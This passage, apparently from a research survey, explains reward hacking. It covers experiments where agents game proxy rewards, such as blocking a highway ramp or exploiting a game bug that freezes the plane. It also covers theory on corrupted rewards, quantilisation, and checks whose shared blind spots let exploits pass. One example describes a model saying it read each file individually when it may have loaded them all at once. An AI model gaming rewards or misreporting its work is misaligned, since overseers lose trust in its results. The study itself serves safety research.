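- **Scope.** The proxy measures too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

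| Simulation | Proxy | Type | Gamed? | Sudden drop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
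| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

A "yes" for gaming means that the true reward fell as Pan and colleagues made the agent's neural network larger. This happened for five of the nine proxies: one of the four misweighted ones, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a scope error. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to show which type is most dangerous, and the types overlap. For example, a reward that ignores political cost is classed as ontological here, but it could also be a misweighting with a weight of zero, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would call it an omitted attribute.

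The count of five also depends on what the experimenters varied. Larger networks did no harm under the misweighted Riverraid proxy, so it counts as safe. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on a proxy of this kind for longer, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy and true reward agreed. But some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which earns a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

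### More capable agents

In the traffic task that rewards average speed, small networks let the autonomous car merge onto the highway, which slightly slows the cars already there. Networks above a certain size blocked the ramp instead, the exploit described in the section on reference policies. At this size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition and saw one for four of the five gamed proxies. Extrapolating from the smaller networks alone would have predicted no problem.

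In the COVID simulation where the proxy reward omitted political cost, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it includes the political cost of making the public accept strict rules before there are visible signs of an outbreak.

Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely the agent could act and how much it could observe. When they gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. More COVID testing had a similar but smaller effect. These results are weaker evidence that capability leads to gaming, because an agent whose proxy reward hasn't risen has not become better at optimising the proxy. Something else must have moved it to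 a worse policy with the same score.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether gaming happened only because their proxies were bad. For each of several policies, they compared the proxy and true returns of 30 episodes. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the agent gamed the proxy. It was lower after training than near the start, but still high. It was negative only for the traffic task that used average speed as a proxy for commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, count speed as a correlated proxy, and they look at single steps of human-like driving instead of whole episodes. A designer therefore can't treat the correlation between two rewards as fixed.

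### How often the true return falls

Pan and colleagues chose their proxies by hand, while Karwowski and colleagues drew theirs at random, in environments small enough to solve almost exactly. Karwowski and colleagues used gridworlds up to 14 squares wide, a gridworld with a cliff the agent may fall off, random environments with up to 512 states, and trees of choices. They also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards that were zero.

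In each environment, two random reward functions were drawn and one was designated the true reward. Mixing the two in different proportions produced ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. Each proxy was then optimised under increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return ended below the highest value it had reached along the way.

By Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, almost all such pairs are hackable on the set of all policies. This is consistent with the experiment, because the theorem concerns whether *any* two policies form a reversal, while the experiment follows one path from a random policy to one that is optimal for the proxy. For example, the three actions with true rewards 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards 2, 1 and 0 give a hackable pair. But if the agent plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(k × proxy reward),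 the true return never falls as the pressure k increases. It is 1.67 at k = 0, 2.49 at k = 1 and 2.95 at k = 3, and it approaches 3. Its rate of change equals the covariance between the two rewards under the current policy, which stays positive because both rewards put the actions in the same order, so the reversals involve policies off this path.

The 19.3 percent counts drops in the true return, so it also doesn't measure how often outcomes are bad. If the true return climbs steadily to half of what is possible and stays there, there is no drop to count. A climb to 90 percent followed by a slip to 89 does count, although the final policy is still far better than the initial random policy. Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, with that random policy as the reference, this would not be gaming.

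The figure is also not an estimate of how often drops occur in real tasks. Drops are rarer when the proxy is close to the true reward, so a different mixture of proxies would have given a different percentage. A different range of discount factors would have changed it too, since Karwowski and colleagues found smaller drops in agents that plan less far ahead. In real tasks, designers don't pick proxies at random, and large systems neither start from random behaviour nor reach an exact optimum. The experiment is better evidence that drops don't require special conditions, since they appeared in every kind of environment the researchers tried, with rewards that nobody had designed to produce them.

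### Training with a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether penalties for departing from a reference policy prevent gaming. They kept the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations and dropped Riverraid. They added a gridworld from Leike and colleagues, in which a robot earns proxy reward for watering tomatoes but also for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered. Their fifth task was training a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

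The penalty in their theorem is on the chi-squared divergence between the visit frequencies of the new policy and the reference policy, which cannot be computed directly in a large environment. They therefore train a second network as a classifier to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. A well-trained classifier's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit frequencies. The ORPO algorithm penalizes the proxy reward by an amount that grows with this ratio, updates the policy, and then retrains the classifier.

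The table gives the median true return over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher returns are better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
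| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, the agents did worse than the reference policy in all five tasks. This doesn't show how often gaming occurs in general, because the experimenters wanted tasks in which it occurs. The size of the losses is more informative. The total cost was 25 times that of the reference policy in the traffic task and eight times in the glucose task.

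The penalty on visits turned all of these losses into gains. In the traffic and glucose simulations, it produced about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the COVID simulation, it prevented gaming but produced only 11 percent of that improvement. In the tomato simulation, the agent trained with the penalty even beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last column is not an upper limit.

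Penalties on actions failed in the glucose simulation. Even at its best strength, the KL penalty scored slightly below the reference policy, and a chi-squared penalty on actions did no better, at −74.8. Small differences in dosing add up over time in this simulation, as explained in the section on reference policies. A penalty weak enough to permit useful changes also permits the harmful drift, and a strong one reproduces the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, the penalty on actions worked nearly as well as the one on visits.

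The evidence for chi-squared over KL divergence is weaker. For the language model, the medians differ by 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. In the COVID simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited. But the same kind of penalty was unreliable in the traffic simulation, where its median was a respectable −1.34 thousand but its standard deviation was 22.6 thousand, so at least one of the five runs must have performed very badly.

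Liu and colleagues object that ORPO is tuned to the penalty strength with the best true return, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward could not identify. The table therefore shows the best result a penalty can achieve, and a designer who has to guess the strength may do worse. Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the penalty on visits works over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on actions.

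In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five tasks. The method trains for the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation. They tried several correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Liu and colleagues admit that when nobody knows the real correlation, it's unclear which of these worst cases matters.

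Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, but this mostly confirms that the optimisation worked, since they had trained the policies for worst-case return. They describe their policies only as competitive on the true reward that the experimenters had written. For a more independent test in the traffic and COVID simulations, they drew 1,000 sets of weights for the features of the true reward at each of several correlations. Their main method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. A variant built on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features absent from training.

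Liu and colleagues also found a practical flaw in ORPO. Its classifier was trained so little that the policy still visited state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the classifier longer reduced these visits and improved the worst case. In the COVID and glucose simulations, the classifier found no such pairs for any policy, but the researchers can't tell whether there were none or the classifier missed them.

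### Repairing the proxy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used the traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato simulations to test whether comparisons by simulated judges can correct a bad proxy.

When a comparison contradicts the proxy, either raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering that of the rejected one can account for it. The method favours lowering by penalising any correction to the preferred run. Where the proxy already agrees with the judge, it penalises corrections to both runs. These penalties weaken over the rounds. The rationale is that designers usually overrate some bad behaviour and seldom underrate good behaviour, so a few reductions should be enough.

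After two rounds of corrections, the repaired proxy gave better policies than every alternative in three of the simulations. In the fourth, traffic, it did as well as a method that learns a whole reward function from comparisons. By the end, its policies matched or beat those of every alternative and outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations. The experimenters ran each method only three times, and in traffic the advantage over the alternatives was not always statistically significant.

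The glucose result is the most surprising because its proxy doesn't fit the method's reasoning. The proxy counts the cost of insulin against the agent and so underrates good treatment, but the repair still worked best. When the experimenters removed the extra penalties on corrections, results became worse and less stable because the learned correction began to reward the reference policy's poor actions.

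Several of the competing methods improved and then got worse as more comparisons came in. The experimenters could see this because they had the true reward, but a designer without it would not know which round to stop at. Further training on the repaired proxy did no harm in the traffic and COVID simulations, but in the glucose simulation performance eventually deteriorated. The comparisons had corrected the proxy only for policies trained no longer than those used during repair.

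### A larger reward model in place of people

Researchers can't write a formula for the true quality of a chatbot's answers, and measuring precisely how that quality changes during optimisation would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three researchers at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised language models against the proxies.

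The gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas fitted it well. They use a distance d, defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and two positive constants, α and β, that depend on the proxy. We can use them to calculate the distance at which the score peaks and the distance at which the whole gain is lost.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
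| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The last row gives the point where gaming begins under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, if the initial model is the reference policy. The decline between the peak and this point is a Goodhart effect but not yet gaming in their sense. With best-of-n sampling, reaching this point takes far more samples than reaching the peak, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 19 samples, it would take about 8,100 samples to lose the gain.

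The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. A known defect of the formula for reinforcement learning is that it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Larger proxy models gave higher peak gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with model size. More data also helped, but proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially.

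The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on gaming. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues found that larger agents game more, but they trained networks from scratch, and the larger ones found strategies that the smaller ones never reached. The language models already had their abilities before the training began, and they were compared at equal KL divergence from their starting points. The comparison also covers just two sizes, so it doesn't show that capability is harmless.

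A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score, although the penalized runs had higher proxy scores. This result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is little help in setting a limit for the other.

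In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of data, for which the 2022 experiments had found no clean rule. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score obtained with each proxy using up to 8,192 samples per prompt.

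They predict that the peak grows in proportion to √(ln M). In their theory, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest of N such draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so they limit the gain to roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations. A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to √(2K), so letting K grow much faster than ln M adds little.

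The returns to more data diminish quickly under this rule. If increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 adds one unit of gold score, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only 0.77 units.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, against 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M itself. But a line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, and the statistical test could not distinguish between the two. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the test favoured √(ln M). When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7 and 96.3 percent, below the 97 to 99 percent given in their abstract.

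Their experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a greater variety of prompts.

The theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's true reward from the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate harder cannot lower the expected true reward, so the theoretical curve levels off. To explain a fall, a theory needs a proxy that has systematic errors, as real reward models do.

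### The choice of the true reward

In all these experiments, the experimenters decide which reward to call true. Two papers that use the glucose simulation choose in opposite ways, so the same generous insulin treatment could count as gaming in one and not in the other. For Pan and colleagues, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Their larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk, but at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. They count this as gaming. For Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, so an agent games the reward by giving too little.

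The experimenters also needed a true reward that a program can calculate, which limited the mistakes they could study. In most of these simulations, they made the proxy by dropping a term from a formula, changing its weight or replacing it with another measurement, so they knew how the proxy differed from the true reward. Designers can't build a simulation that measures something they have overlooked. A penalty or repair that works when the proxy omits a political cost may still fail when it omits something of a different kind.

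Reward models avoid the short formula, but the gold model only approximates human judgement. A proxy that learns from the gold model's labels also learns its mistakes, and the experiment counts exploiting those mistakes as an improvement. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on their larger reward model because it too could be gamed with enough optimisation pressure.

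## Proofs about what can be known without the true reward

Experimenters can recognise gaming in a simulation because they wrote the true reward. Outside simulations, people usually see only what an agent does and what proxy reward it gets. Suppose an agent can choose action x, with a proxy reward of 10, or action y, with a proxy reward of 5, and it settles on x. In one world, the true rewards are also 10 and 5. In another, x is an exploit with a true reward of 0, and y is still worth 5. The agent games its reward only in the second world, but its behaviour and proxy rewards are the same in both.

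No test that uses only behaviour and proxy rewards can tell these worlds apart, because it receives the same input in both. If a randomised test raises an alarm 90 percent of the time in the second world, it also raises a false alarm 90 percent of the time in the first. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so people need other knowledge that makes one of the worlds less plausible.

The same problem arises when a program, called a verifier, checks a language model's answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the accepted answers into correct ones and exploits. If the verifier accepts 80 percent of all answers, it could be that 80 percent are correct, or that 30 percent are correct and 50 percent are exploits. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a model that says it will read each file individually. The model may do so, or it may load all the files with one command and write exactly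 the same text. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text which had happened.

According to a theorem in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), no behavioural test can separate two hypotheses about a model if they predict the same behaviour in every tested situation. Testing more situations therefore helps only if the two hypotheses predict different behaviour in at least one of them. The theorem is nearly true by definition, and it matters mainly for models that can recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. The paper presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

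### The corrupted-reward model

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models this obstacle. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward, the only reward the agent sees. The two rewards are equal in most states. In CoastRunners, the corruption function raises the observed reward in the lagoon. In another of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The model represents both cases in the same way, so it covers tampering as well as gaming.

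They judge a policy by its worst-case regret, which is the most true reward it could lose in any possible environment compared with an agent that knows which environment it is in. Their Theorem 11 states that *if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest worst-case regret.*

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy behaves identically in both worlds, so its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Suppose the best policy in the first world averages 0.9 and the worst averages 0.1. In the mirror world, the worst policy becomes the best and averages 0.9. A policy that averages g in the first world has a regret of 0.9 − g there and g − 0.1 in the mirror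 world. The two regrets add up to 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more.

The loss can be much larger than this bound suggests. Suppose an agent can stay in any of 100 states. Whatever its policy, it spends at most 1 percent of its time in at least one of them, and that state could be the only one with any true reward. Every policy can therefore lose 99 percent of the available reward, and in the worst case no policy does better than picking a state at random.

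Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states have corrupted rewards, and that designers may know that some states are safe, such as the lab where they built the robot. They reject the assumption that every observed reward is nearly right, because all their examples violate it.

Limiting the number of corrupted states does not guarantee low regret. Theorem 16 concerns two agents, one that maximises the observed reward and one that uses it only as evidence and maximises the expected *true* reward. In some environments with n risky states, both have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.99 for 100 states. This holds even if the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. After exploring, each agent prefers one state. The same observations could come from a world with only two corrupted states, where the preferred state has the lowest true reward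 and another state has the highest.

The result for the second agent is more surprising, because that agent does not aim for a high reading. It fails because it can learn about a state's reward only from that state, where it always gets the same false reading.

### Observing a state from elsewhere

An agent can do better if it can learn about a state without being in it, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Their Theorem 19 assumes that at most q states give false readings, whether about themselves or about other states. The agent can then learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states.

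The second case holds because a majority vote gives the true reward. At most q readings are false, and all the correct ones agree. If at most one state may be corrupted, three readings are always enough, and two are enough if they agree, because they can't both be false. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can plan with them. Theorem 20 shows that if the agent then maximises expected true reward, its average regret per step tends to zero.

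Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if no state is corrupted. Careful human evaluations in a safe lab can meet it, and so can stories, which describe the value of many situations and are available in many places. Learning from a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, because these actions mostly give information about states that are easy to reach.

The theorem works well for a sensor that fails in particular places. It doesn't help if people misjudge the shower wherever they are, because all the readings are then wrong in the same way and the vote gives the same wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

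### Choosing at random among good options

Without such extra readings, an agent can still reduce the damage by not always choosing the option with the highest proxy reward. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent picks at random from the options that score well enough. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent explores all n states, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

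They assume that for any δ, at most a share δ of the states have rewards below δ, so the list contains about (1 − δ)n states or more. At most q of them are corrupted, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupted, the agent chooses from roughly the top 3 percent and its regret is at most about 0.06. If 1 percent are corrupted, the bound is 0.19, and if 10 percent are, it is about 0.53.

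The agent must randomise over outcomes, not just actions. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupted one, an agent that picks random actions nearly always reaches the corrupted state, whereas a quantilising agent picks each state half the time. Randomising over high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, since many of them may get their reward from the same exploit. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a general version that chooses between policies with different sources of reward. Its guarantee is weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling, and they say it is unsuitable for practical use.

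They also tested the simple version on a small grid with a corrupted tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.01, and the quantilising agent averaged 0.77 at a threshold of 0.8. With only one goal tile, the quantilising agent averaged 0.05 at the same threshold and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. Choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupted tile would have given 0.45, so the agent evidently did not choose evenly at the higher threshold. High rewards are rare in this grid, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

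A more general form samples from the top fraction p of a trusted distribution over options, ranked by proxy reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition under which no option becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before. For any nonnegative measure of harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/p times that of the trusted distribution. In the earlier example of a language model that writes an exploit once in a million attempts, sampling from the top 1 percent raises this to at most once in 10,000. The other responses are all good, because a quarter of the model's original responses were good, which is more than enough to fill the top 1 percent.

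The factor of 1/p applies to a single choice. An agent that picks each of ten successive actions from the top tenth can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely, so it should choose among whole plans instead.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even though nobody has inspected the apple. It then asks where trusted distributions come from, which is a serious difficulty because a distribution based on human behaviour may contain few plans much better than what people already do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimisation would significantly reduce performance, and doesn't consider it a worthwhile safety measure.

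### What each kind of data leaves open

A designer can infer rewards from what people do or say instead of reading them from a sensor. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what nobody can learn from such data, even in unlimited amounts. They treat a data source as a function of the true reward. If two reward functions produce the same data, nobody can use that source to tell them apart. The difference is harmless if both functions lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy.

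The table leaves out the rewards for events that can't happen, which no source needs to reveal.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
| --- | --- |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of someone who makes random mistakes, with costly mistakes less likely | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| The exact return of complete runs | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
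| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of runs | Scaling, and in some environments other changes that keep the order of the rewards and leave 0 at 0 |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the true reward than perfect ones. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Someone who never makes mistakes would make the same choices if the rewards were 3, 1 and 0. In the usual model of noise, people choose the better option more reliably when the gap in reward is larger. They would choose the first outcome over the second 73 percent of the time under the true rewards and 88 percent under the alternative.

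The difference matters if an agent must choose between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should choose the middle outcome if it is worth 2 and the coin toss if it is worth 1. This is why Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as a source that may not determine the optimal policy. They find that the ambiguity of most other sources is harmless for an agent that becomes optimal in the environment that produced the data.

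Agents often don't reach the optimal policy, though, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. Data on optimal actions can't distinguish true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 from proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and this proxy is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Noisy comparisons of complete runs are more informative. The only shaping they can't rule out adds the same amount to every policy's return, so a reward model that fitted unlimited comparisons of this kind would be unhackable. But real reward models learn from limited data that may contain no exploits, and the result holds only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

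Harmless ambiguity in a learned reward can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so they differ only by S′-redistribution, and data on a person's actions can't distinguish them. If the probability of A rises to 0.6, the average stays at 1 under the first pair but rises to 21 under the second. More generally, Theorem 4.2 of the 2022 paper shows that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward learned in one can have any expected value in the other. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

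Wrong assumptions about how people choose cause further errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the standard methods for inferring rewards from behaviour are highly sensitive to small errors in the discount factor. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several rewards may fit the data and choose the option that does best under the least favourable of those rewards. Liu and colleagues use the same strategy for correlated proxies.

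Some loss can remain even when the available data is used perfectly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) divides the reward for a program into a part that tests can measure and a hidden part. If the written description of the task is ambiguous, the paper's bound on regret includes a term that running more tests can't remove.

### Behaviour without assumptions about rationality

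All these results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that turns the one into the other. A person who steers a boat in circles might be a skilled driver who wants points, a poor driver who wants to finish, or someone who hates the lagoon and always does the opposite of what would best satisfy their preferences.

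Preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. An explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. A planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is hardly longer than that description. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a reward from its negative, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward takes only a few extra instructions and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

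They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these absurd ones because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. This is a conjecture, and their other results assume a "reasonable" programming language, where the meaning of "reasonable" is left partly to intuition.

Designers can easily rule out the reversed reward, because almost everyone believes that people do not consistently do what is worst for them. This belief must come from something other than records of behaviour, which fit both explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. It is harder to choose assumptions about which of a person's habits are mistakes and which reflect what the person wants.

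### Knowledge that rules out one of the worlds

In the opening example, the proxy rewards for x and y are 10 and 5, and the true reward for x is either 10 or 0. If a trusted policy has often chosen x and people were satisfied with the results, the designer can conclude that the true reward is 10. If it has seldom chosen x, the designer can use the chi-squared bound to limit how far the new policy moves from the trusted one. Alternatively, people can compare the two policies' behaviour directly, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

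Knowing the proxy's correlation with the true reward rules out worlds in which the proxy is too misleading. If a reference policy sometimes takes each action, the correlation is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so knowing that it is positive is enough to rule out the second. But if there are many other actions and the policy very rarely takes x, the correlation could be close to 1 in both worlds. Knowing a limit on the angle between the two rewards similarly rules out true rewards whose directions differ most from the proxy's, which is why early stopping can be safe.

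### A second measurement with independent errors

A second measurement helps if it gives different results in the two worlds. For the model that promised to read each file, a record of its commands is enough to check whether it did. Many coding benchmarks, including *EvilGenie* (2025), hold back some tests because code written only to pass the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones.

A theorem in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states that if several checks have independent errors, the gaming rate is at most the product of their miss rates, 1 − s_k, where s_k is the probability that check k detects a false claim. Three checks that each catch 80 percent of false claims would together miss 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of them. The proof supports this limit for false claims that escape detection, but not for attempts to make them, because the theorem's assumptions allow a penalty that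 only cancels the gain from a false claim. An agent facing such a penalty loses nothing by making false claims all the time.

The crucial assumption is that the checks are independent. If all three have the same blind spot, together they miss 20 percent of false claims, the same as one check alone. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's proxy reward and the diagnostic score meant to expose gaming both depended on the length of the answer. After training, the diagnostic score was close to 0.99 for almost every answer, although almost all were wrong. The paper concludes that a diagnostic score must be structurally independent of the proxy.

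When measurements have independent errors, their accuracy can also be estimated without any true labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that one rater is not enough. Suppose a rater approves 30 percent of short answers and 60 percent of long ones. If the rater makes no errors, these are the true shares of good answers. But if the rater approves 20 percent of bad answers and 70 percent of good ones, the true shares are 20 and 80 percent.

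With three verifiers, we can recover the error rates. *FUSE* (2026) uses a method that assumes the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. Any correlation between two verifiers must then come from the truth. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ measure how closely each verifier tracks the truth, the covariances of the three pairs are c₁c₂, c₁c₃ and c₂c₃. If these are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, the only positive solution is c₁ = 0.4, c₂ = 0.3 and c₃ = 0.2. The verifiers' accuracies are then 70, 65 and 60 percent, provided half the answers are correct and each verifier is equally reliable on good and bad answers. In general, the method also uses three-way agreement for information about the share of correct answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) takes that share from a few labelled examples instead.

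Gaming is likely to violate the independence assumption, because an exploit that fools one verifier may fool others like it. The method would then treat the shared error as the truth and overestimate the verifiers' accuracy. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption because language models share training data and methods. The data then determine only a range of possible values. A single verifier's errors may also be linked across the answers it judges. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found substantial dependence within groups of answers that a training algorithm compares with one another, and adding more verifiers to a vote doesn't remove it. The experiment could not separate two possible causes, related errors and differences in difficulty between prompts.

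### A known rate of honest success

Some tasks have a known limit on how often an agent can succeed honestly. If the verifier accepts 80 percent of answers and at most 30 percent can be honest successes, at least 50 percent of all answers must be exploits. The calculation gives only a minimum, so if the verifier accepts 25 percent, anywhere from none to all of those accepted answers could be exploits.

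Impossible tasks make the calculation simplest, because every success is gaming. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) asks models for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Each task comes with a certificate that explains why the evidence doesn't support a conclusion and lists what an honest answer must contain. These certificates are hard to get right. In an early task about vitamin D, the evidence on mortality was insufficient, but the certificate penalised only overclaiming in favour of the vitamin. A confident answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality therefore passed as honest, until the researchers changed the certificate to penalise unsupported conclusions in both directions.

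If a model never succeeds in 100 independent attempts at impossible tasks, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that its gaming rate on such tasks is below 3 percent. To extend this bound to ordinary tasks, the designer must assume that the model games them no more often, which may be false if the model recognises impossible tasks as tests.

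## Experiments that detect gaming without the true reward

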